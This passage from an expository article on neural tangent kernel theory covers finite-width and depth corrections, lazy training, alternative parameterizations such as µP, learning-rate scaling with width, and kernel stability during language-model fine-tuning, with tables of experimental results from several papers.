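| Feature kernel | close to 1/n |

The theorem guarantees only that the tangent kernel changes by at most order 1/√n, so the kernel was more stable than guaranteed. In the running example, neurons can switch off but never on, so ReLU's kink causes the kernel to decrease by order 1/√n. With many training images, neurons can switch in both directions, which may explain why this effect did not dominate.

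These rates also explain why Lee and colleagues predicted training more accurately from a network's own initial kernel than from the infinite-width kernel. At random initialization, a network's kernel differs from the limit by an amount of order 1/√n, but training then changes it by only about 1/n. In the running example at n = 10,000, the initial deviation is typically 0.017 and the change during training is about 0.003. Most of the error therefore comes from the random initialization, and using the network's own initial kernel removes that part.

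Lee and colleagues also trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192. The mean and spread of their outputs followed the predicted curves throughout training and differed noticeably from those of the Bayesian posterior.

The most ambitious test in "Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent" compared a wide residual network, a type of convolutional image classifier, with its linearization. The network had 1,024 channels per layer. Both were trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using squared loss, momentum and mini-batches of eight images. Their outputs, losses and accuracies stayed similar throughout training, although the paper's theorem covers only fully connected networks and full-batch gradient descent.

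This agreement depended on the experimental settings. Lee and colleagues used learning rates low enough for training to resemble gradient flow, and widths large enough to keep the error small. The gap between a network and its linearization shrank with width but grew with dataset size. With cross-entropy on the full MNIST training set, the gap could become much larger late in training, when some outputs kept growing.

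### Corrections from finite width and depth

The change in the tangent kernel comes from interactions between layers. In the running example, the derivatives with respect to the output weights depend on the input weights, and vice versa, so training one layer changes the other layer's part of the kernel. If no neuron switches off, gradient flow changes the kernel at the rate

dΘ/dt = −η(f − y) · 4f/n.

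The factor 1/n makes this a small correction to the infinite-width description, in which the rate is zero.

A deeper network has more pairs of layers that can interact. The correction is easiest to calculate if the identity function replaces ReLU and every hidden layer has width n. With L layers of weights, the kernel at x = 1 starts at about L. To leading order in 1/n, and on average over the initial weights, two layers that are d layers apart add

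−η(f − y) · 4df/n

to its rate of change. Summing over all pairs multiplies the rate for neighboring layers by (L³ − L)/6. The output itself moves about L times as fast as the error alone would imply, so it needs less time to reach the target. As it rises from 0 to 1, the kernel grows by about (L² − 1)/(3n), or by a fraction

(L² − 1)/(3Ln) ≈ L/(3n)

of its initial value. At width 1,000, this is 0.05 percent for two layers of weights, 0.33 percent for ten and 3.3 percent for a hundred. The important quantity is therefore depth divided by width.

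Depth also amplifies random variation at initialization. In a ReLU network with He initialization, the preactivations of one layer are n independent Gaussian variables, given the activations below them. Their common variance determines how strong the signal is. From one layer to the next, this variance is multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. After H hidden layers, the relative variance of the signal strength is

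(1 + 5/n)ᴴ − 1,

which is about 5H/n when H is much smaller than n.

| Hidden layers | Width | Depth divided by width | Typical variation in signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 79% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 23% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 23% |

A network of width 1,000 can be close to the limit with ten layers and far from it with a hundred. Theorems that fix the depth and let the width grow do not show this, because the ratio of depth to width goes to zero.

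### Can an NTK network learn representations?

The physicists Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida base a defense of the NTK parameterization on the corrections to the infinite-width limit. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), they use methods from physics to study networks of finite width, expanding a network's behavior in powers of depth divided by width. The leading term is the infinite-width limit. The next term includes changes in the features and the tangent kernel, and the remaining error is of order (depth/width)².

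A finite network under the NTK parameterization learns representations, and the ratio of its depth to its width determines how much. Critics object that NTK networks lose the ability to learn features as they grow, but Roberts and Yaida reply that this happens only if the width grows much faster than the depth. They consider depth-to-width ratios of about 0.01, and at most 0.1, typical of networks that work well in practice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a ratio of 0.008.

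A higher ratio increases feature learning, but it also increases the variation between random initializations, so some networks will have exploding or vanishing gradients. Roberts and Yaida therefore expect an intermediate ratio to work best.

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, extends the argument to a family of scalings from the NTK parameterization to mean-field scaling and µP. Large networks anywhere in this family can keep learning representations if their depth scales appropriately with width. Depth must grow in proportion to width under the NTK parameterization but can stay fixed under µP. This is consistent with Yang and Hu's dichotomy theorem, which assumes a fixed depth.

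The reply is correct that the NTK parameterization does not rule out feature learning, but it is less convincing as a description of practical networks. In the linear example above, a ratio of 0.01 changes the kernel by only about 0.3 percent. Larger outputs, higher learning rates and more data can all increase the change, but then the first correction may no longer be enough. Widening an NTK network at fixed depth still weakens its feature learning. Roberts and Yaida see a compensating advantage in the small corrections, which make the network's behavior calculable. Under µP, the changes are too large for such an expansion, so the network is harder to analyze.

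### Image classifiers that lose accuracy when lazy

A network can follow its linearization closely and still perform poorly. Chizat and colleagues tested this in 2019 by making convolutional networks lazy. They subtracted the initial output of VGG-11, a standard image classifier, from its current output and multiplied the difference by a constant α between 1 and 10⁷. As α grew, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell substantially and then leveled off.

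They then widened VGG-11 by a factor of eight and ResNet-18, a residual network, by a factor of seven, to help the lazy versions perform better. At α = 10⁷, each input activated the same neurons before and after training, which indicates that the networks were effectively linear in their parameters. The table compares these networks with ordinarily trained ones and with two methods that classify images using features fixed in advance.

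| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Random fixed features | – | 84.2% |
| Hand-designed fixed features | – | 82.3% |

The lazy networks did much worse than even the fixed features. A lack of feature learning is only part of the reason, because the lazy networks also failed to fit the training images. They had enough parameters, but Chizat and colleagues found that the linearized problem was poorly conditioned, with eigenvalues so small for some error patterns that training barely reduced them. They cite a linearized convolutional network with a specially designed architecture that avoided this problem and reached 77.4 percent. The loss in performance from laziness is therefore probably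 smaller than it appears in the table, though still considerable.

These results are compatible with the agreement that Lee and colleagues found in their wide residual network. They tested whether the network matched its own linearization under the same settings, whereas Chizat and colleagues compared lazy networks with networks trained for high accuracy. A network can be nearly linear at one combination of learning rate and output scale but perform better at another, where it is no longer nearly linear.

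The relative performance of finite and infinitely wide networks also depends on the architecture. Lee and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which infinitely wide networks did as well as finite ones, or better, for many fully connected architectures, but finite networks did better for convolutional architectures without pooling.

### A limit that keeps the proportions of a finite network

The NTK limit also loses properties of ordinary networks other than feature learning. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues raised three such objections in 2020, in *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization*. The relative widths of the layers can strongly affect training in a finite network but have no effect in the NTK limit. The limit also differs from a standard network in the balance between weights and biases and in the scale of the learning rate.

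Their solution, the improved standard parameterization, separates the width of the original network from the factor by which it grows. Each layer has a base width N, and its actual width is n = sN. A preactivation is then

h = (1/√s) Σ Wⱼzⱼ + B,

where the sum has n terms, the trainable weights Wⱼ start with variance σ_w²/N and the trainable bias B starts with variance σ_b². At s = 1, this is exactly the standard parameterization at width N. The infinite-width limit sends s to infinity and keeps N fixed, so the kernel still depends on the proportions of the original network.

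With C for the average E[φ(u)φ(v)] of two activations, the recursions for the tangent kernel are

- Θₗ₊₁ = σ_w² Θₗ Dₗ₊₁ + σ_w² C + σ_b² under the NTK parameterization, and
- Θₗ₊₁ = σ_w² Θₗ Dₗ₊₁ + N C + 1 under the improved standard parameterization.

The term with C comes from the last layer's weights, and the term after it from the last layer's bias. Under the improved parameterization, the weights of a wide layer contribute more than those of a narrow layer, and the balance between weights and biases depends on N, as it does in a standard network.

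In the running example with a base width of 100, the output weights contribute 50 to the kernel and the input weights contribute ½, whatever the actual width. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first step raises the output by about 0.05, and the output layer accounts for 99 percent of the change. The same is true of a standard network of width 100, whereas under the NTK parameterization each layer accounts for half of the change.

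Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues compared the two infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10, using fully connected, convolutional and residual architectures, up to 8,000 training images, and many combinations of depth and base width. The two kernels usually had very similar test errors for the same architecture. The new kernel could outperform the NTK version in fully connected networks with five hidden layers when the base widths were carefully tuned.

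The lost proportions therefore seem to matter more for describing how a standard network trains than for the accuracy of its final predictions. The improved parameterization also leads to a fixed kernel, so it does not reduce the gap that Chizat and colleagues found between lazy and ordinary training.

### Standard networks at learning rates the theory calls unstable

Wide standard networks train stably in practice and learn useful features, but infinite-width theory appeared to rule this out for networks with one global learning rate. According to the theory, if the learning rate falls as 1/n, where n is the width, the features stop changing during training as the network widens, and if it falls more slowly, the output diverges. Haas and colleagues examined this contradiction in 2025.

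The experiments used fully connected networks of up to 16,384 neurons per layer, trained on images and artificial data, and GPT-style language models with widths of up to 4,096 and up to 1.4 billion parameters. All runs used a single pass through the data. The experiments included a search at each width for the best learning rate and the largest stable one. The table shows approximately how the largest stable rate depended on the width n.

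| Network | Optimizer | Loss | Largest stable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gradient descent | Squared | 1/n |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | Gradient descent | Cross-entropy | constant |
| Fully connected, deep | Gradient descent | Cross-entropy | 1/√n |
| Language model | Gradient descent | Cross-entropy | 1/√n |
| Language model with trainable normalization | Adam | Cross-entropy | about 1/√n |
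| Language model without it | Adam | Cross-entropy | closer to 1/n |

The best learning rate often followed the largest stable one. If two rates are equal at width 1, one proportional to 1/√n is 128 times larger at width 16,384 than one proportional to 1/n.

Networks trained with the squared loss behave as the older theory predicts. Under cross-entropy, the gradient stays bounded however large the outputs become, so the outputs can diverge without destabilizing the rest of the network. Haas and colleagues call this regime "controlled divergence".

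The effects on a deep standard network trained by gradient descent with cross-entropy are as follows.

| Quantity | Learning rate of order 1/n | Learning rate of order 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the outputs | order 1 | √n |
| Change in later hidden layers | 1/√n | order 1 |
| Change in the first hidden layer | n^(−3/2) | 1/n |

At the higher rate, the later hidden layers learn features even in the infinite-width limit. Haas and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 by measuring how much each layer's weight updates changed its preactivations. The change was the same at all widths in the later hidden layers but shrank in the first layer as width grew. The predicted exponents were already accurate in networks with at most 512 neurons per layer.

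#### Other explanations

Everett and colleagues suggested that theory overestimates how strongly weight updates align with the activations they multiply, but their measurements combined several sources of alignment. Haas and colleagues separated the change in a preactivation into a part caused by the layer's new weights and a part caused by its changed inputs. In language models, they found that alignment declined somewhat during training but hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. This supports Yang and Hu's stricter assumption, including for the output layer.

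Haas and colleagues also considered whether networks recover from high learning rates by moving to regions of lower curvature. In a simple linear model under the standard parameterization, this mechanism still required a learning rate of order 1/n. Depth and long training did not explain the results either, because the gap between theory and practice was larger in shallow networks after a single pass through the data.

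If cross-entropy outperforms the squared loss because it tolerates large outputs, its advantage should mostly disappear under µP, where the outputs stay finite. Haas and colleagues tested this with eight-layer networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Cross-entropy was much better than the squared loss under the standard parameterization, but the two were competitive under µP.

The explanation also accounts for an apparent conflict about learning-rate transfer. Everett and colleagues had found that the standard parameterization with µP's layerwise learning rates transfers well between language models of different widths. For image classifiers, Haas and colleagues found that the best rate fell as the width grew. They trace the difference to the number of outputs, k, because changed features can move the outputs by an amount proportional to about

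1 + √(n/k).

At a width of 4,096, this factor is only 1.3 for 50,000 possible words, compared with 21 for ten image classes. The language models may therefore show the same problem once their width is much larger than their vocabulary size.

#### Consequences for the NTK limit

The results narrow the conditions under which a kernel limit describes a standard network. With the squared loss, the learning rate must shrink to order 1/n for training to stay stable, and the kernel description applies. With cross-entropy, the learning rate can be higher by a factor of √n, and at such rates the features change and the tangent kernel diverges. Haas and colleagues suggest that a rescaled kernel might still be useful there.

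The same reasoning applies to the NTK parameterization. A learning rate of order 1/√n in the standard parameterization corresponds to an NTK rate that grows as √n. By Yang and Hu's exponents, all the hidden layers, including the first, then change by order 1, while the output grows as √n. An NTK network trained with cross-entropy should therefore be able to learn features at such rates. The usual kernel limit excludes these rates because it keeps the learning rate constant as the width grows.

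Haas and colleagues believe that many conclusions from earlier comparisons between finite networks and kernels would change at the best learning rates. For example, a wide network that matches its kernel at a low learning rate may learn different features, and generalize differently, at a rate chosen for accuracy.

### Parameterizations in current use

Haas and colleagues described the standard parameterization with one global learning rate as the dominant practice in 2025, with engineers retuning the rate at each model size. Some common additions help control its problems. Trainable normalization layers allow higher learning rates, and a penalty called the z-loss discourages very large outputs. Some developers also remove weight decay from the embedding layer, which otherwise learns too slowly in a wide network.

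µP and the standard parameterization with separate learning rates for each layer are the main alternatives in scaling research in 2026. Haas and colleagues recommend µP's learning rates over a single global rate, even though they show why the global rate works better than expected. Leading AI companies rarely publish such details for their closed models, so the exact mix of methods at the largest scale is unclear.

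The NTK parameterization remains mainly a theoretical tool. Everett and colleagues showed that, with Adam and suitable learning rates for each layer, it can train large transformers about as well as other parameterizations. However, those learning rates differ from the ones that give the fixed-kernel limit. Knowing whether a large model uses the NTK parameterization therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether its kernel stays fixed.

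### How far the kernel moves in modern networks

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the tangent kernel of a vision transformer on ten training examples for 800 epochs, or passes through the data. The kernel changed most in the first 50 epochs and looked virtually the same from about epoch 219 to the end.

This differs from the NTK limit, where the kernel stays at its initial value throughout training. A linear model around the initial weights would miss the early changes, although one around the weights at epoch 219 might describe much of the remaining training. The late stability is also weaker evidence than it seems, since any kernel stops changing once the weights have nearly stopped moving.

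A network can also train successfully while its derivatives move far from their initial values. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) add random noise and a penalty on large weights to gradient flow. They prove that the expected squared loss of a wide enough network with smooth activation functions then falls exponentially to a small floor. The proof requires the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay away from zero with high probability, but does not require the weights to stay near their initial values. In their experiments with the standard parameterization, the derivatives changed noticeably.

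#### Fine-tuning of language models

Fine-tuning seems more likely to fall in the kernel regime, because it starts from a network that already performs well and usually changes it only a little. But the original theorems don't apply, since they assume independent random weights and pretraining makes the weights depend on one another. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel of a pretrained transformer still stays stable during fine-tuning if the network is wide enough.

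Actual models may not be wide enough to follow the limit closely. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Malladi and colleagues in which fine-tuning was sometimes close to linear and sometimes not. Malladi and colleagues found that a meaningful prompt, which makes the new task resemble pretraining, was important for kernel behavior.

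Rahimi Afzal and colleagues make fine-tuning more linear by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖ω − ω(0)‖² for moving away from the pretrained weights. Under the squared loss, they prove that the distance moved by time t is at most

2K‖r(0)‖(1 − e^(−λt))/λ,

where K bounds the network's derivatives and r(0) is the initial error. The distance can never exceed 2K‖r(0)‖/λ, whereas without the penalty the bound grows in proportion to time. A stronger penalty keeps the network closer to the pretrained one, but can also prevent it from learning the task well. Their bound on the gap between the network and its linearization still grows with time, so it cannot guarantee close agreement over a long training run.

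Direct measurements in large models are still limited. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, and found a mean weight drift below 0.011 in every group of parameters. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime, but a small mean drift does not establish that, because many small aligned changes can have a large combined effect.

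Kowsher and Chen also have indirect evidence. They used kernel theory to predict which positions in a text matter most for fine-tuning. In models that read from left to right, these were the last positions. Computing gradients for only 100 to 500 positions matched or exceeded full fine-tuning in nearly all their tests. But Kowsher and Chen describe the theory as "a predictive design model rather than an exact description", and two of their three main theorems use a simpler kernel built from the model's hidden activations. The theory's success shows that a kernel can be useful for choosing a training method even if the kernel changes during training.

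The choice of measure also matters. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses cosine similarity to track the tangent kernels of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B during fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. Cosine similarity compares the patterns of two kernels but not their overall size. If every entry of a kernel doubled, the similarity would still be 1, although the network would learn twice as fast. Cosine similarity would therefore not detect the uniform part of the inflation that Jacot and colleagues saw in their first experiment.
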